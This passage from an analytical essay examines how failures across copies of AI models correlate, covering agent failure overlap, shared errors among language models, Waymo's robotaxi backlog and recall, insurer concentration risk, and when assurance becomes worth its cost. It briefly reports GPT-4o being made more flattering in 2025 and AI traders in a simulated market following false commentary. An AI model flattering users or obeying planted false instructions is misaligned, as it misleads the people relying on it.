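A company has to weigh these costs against the harm that assurance prevents. If robots fail independently, ten times as many robots cause ten times as many accidents, so preventing accidents is worth the same per robot as before. But copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so their failures may not be independent.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents failed the same tasks. The agents ran on the same small model and worked one after the other on 6,000 tasks. One failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed 36.3%. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90%, compared with an expected 24%. The second agent received the first one's work, which may explain part of this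 overlap. In another setup, copies that could not see each other's work still had an overlap of about 83%.

Giving one of the agents a different model made their failures less closely linked, but choosing that model from a different company brought no consistent further improvement. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of diversity. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that two suppliers may sell services built on the same model.

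Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data.

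Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how such figures should be read. Two models may fail together simply because a question is hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, most of the correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. They add that the adjustment can hide real similarity, because if all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. The reason models fail together hardly affects the size of an accident, but it matters more for the remedy, because buying a second model will not help much if the task itself is hard.

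Correlation between failures does not by itself raise their average number. If each of 10 million robots has a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is 100,000 failures a year, whether the robots fail independently or all fail together about once a century. Expected loss grows faster than the number of robots only if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones.

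Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many requested it at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one car could require moving another first.

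If *N* cars ask for help at once and each of *m* employees needs one minute per car, the last car waits *N* / *m* minutes and the total wait is about *N*² / (2*m*). With 50 employees, the total is 10,000 minutes for 1,000 cars and four times that for 2,000 cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. After the power cut, it began to adapt them to its larger fleet and sent the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

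In financial markets, traders who make the same mistake can push a price in one direction. If the errors of *N* traders have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

Adding traders reduces only the first part. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in 64 trading situations and estimated the second part at 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021. In the paper's simulated market, AI traders with accurate information brought the price closer to the asset's true value. But when they all read the same commentary falsely claiming the asset was overvalued by 25–30%, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow false instructions.

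Insurers worry about the same pattern. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a failure at an AI provider that causes a thousand losses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers. In its worst case, a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage sets off an economic slowdown that costs several trillion dollars. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that insurers lack the data to estimate directly how strongly such losses cluster.

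### Repairs that reach every copy

Central control also lets a company repair every copy at once. Suppose a fault in the robots causes one accident per 100,000 robot-days, the company discovers it after the first accident, and a repair takes a week. With 1,000 robots, the first accident comes after 100 days on average, and there are about 1.07 accidents in all, or one per 930 robots. With 10 million robots, the first accident comes within 15 minutes on average, and about 700 more follow before the repair is ready, or one per 14,000 robots. Each owner's risk is therefore about 15 times lower in the larger fleet.

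Trout and colleagues argue that shared failures may do less damage than insurers fear, partly because AI companies patch faults quickly and most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider. When OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering in 2025, it reversed the change within about a week. As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss from a weakness common to many AI systems. But OpenAI had also introduced the flattering behaviour through a central update, so central updates can spread faults as quickly as they fix them.

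A company can often restrict its product long before it can repair it. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis, nearly its whole American fleet, after at least 13 incidents in which cars drove into highway construction zones. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026), Waymo limited freeway driving immediately, while it was developing the repair.

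Quick repairs help most when accidents come one at a time and the early ones serve as a warning. If a fault stays hidden until a power cut and then stops every robot at once, the company learns of it only after the harm has happened.

### When growth makes a method worth buying

To compare costs and benefits per robot, suppose a hidden fault has a 1% chance each year of stopping all the robots together, and that this would do $100 × *N*^1.2 of harm. The exponent 1.2 is an assumption that makes harm grow somewhat faster than the number of robots. Then

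expected loss per robot = 0.01 × $100 × *N*^1.2 / *N* = $1 × *N*^0.2.

This is about $4 per robot with 1,000 robots and $25 per robot with 10 million. We also assume that each method in the table would remove this risk completely. The $10 million proof is worth its price above about 680,000 robots, because its cost per robot falls as deployment grows while its benefit per robot rises. The 1% check costs $10 per robot at any scale, and its benefit exceeds that above 100,000 robots. The $200 sensor and the 23% check cost too much even at 10 million robots, unless they also prevent other accidents.

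If harm grew only in proportion to the number of robots, the expected loss would be $1 per robot at any fleet size. The proof would break even only at 10 million robots, and the 1% check would never be worth $10. Growth therefore helps to justify a one-off cost as long as the benefit per unit does not fall. It helps to justify a per-unit or per-use cost only if that cost falls or the benefit per unit rises. A test becomes more affordable if sales grow faster than the number of versions and configurations that need testing.

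These thresholds count the whole loss to society, but a company cannot lose more than it owns, so growth can eventually weaken its reason to pay for a check. If the robot company has $5 billion and is liable for all harm up to that amount, its expected loss can never exceed 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million a year. It would buy the 1% check once it had 100,000 robots, but above 5 million robots the check would cost more than $50 million and the company would do better to drop it. With 10 million robots, the company would need at least $10 billion at stake to keep paying for the check.
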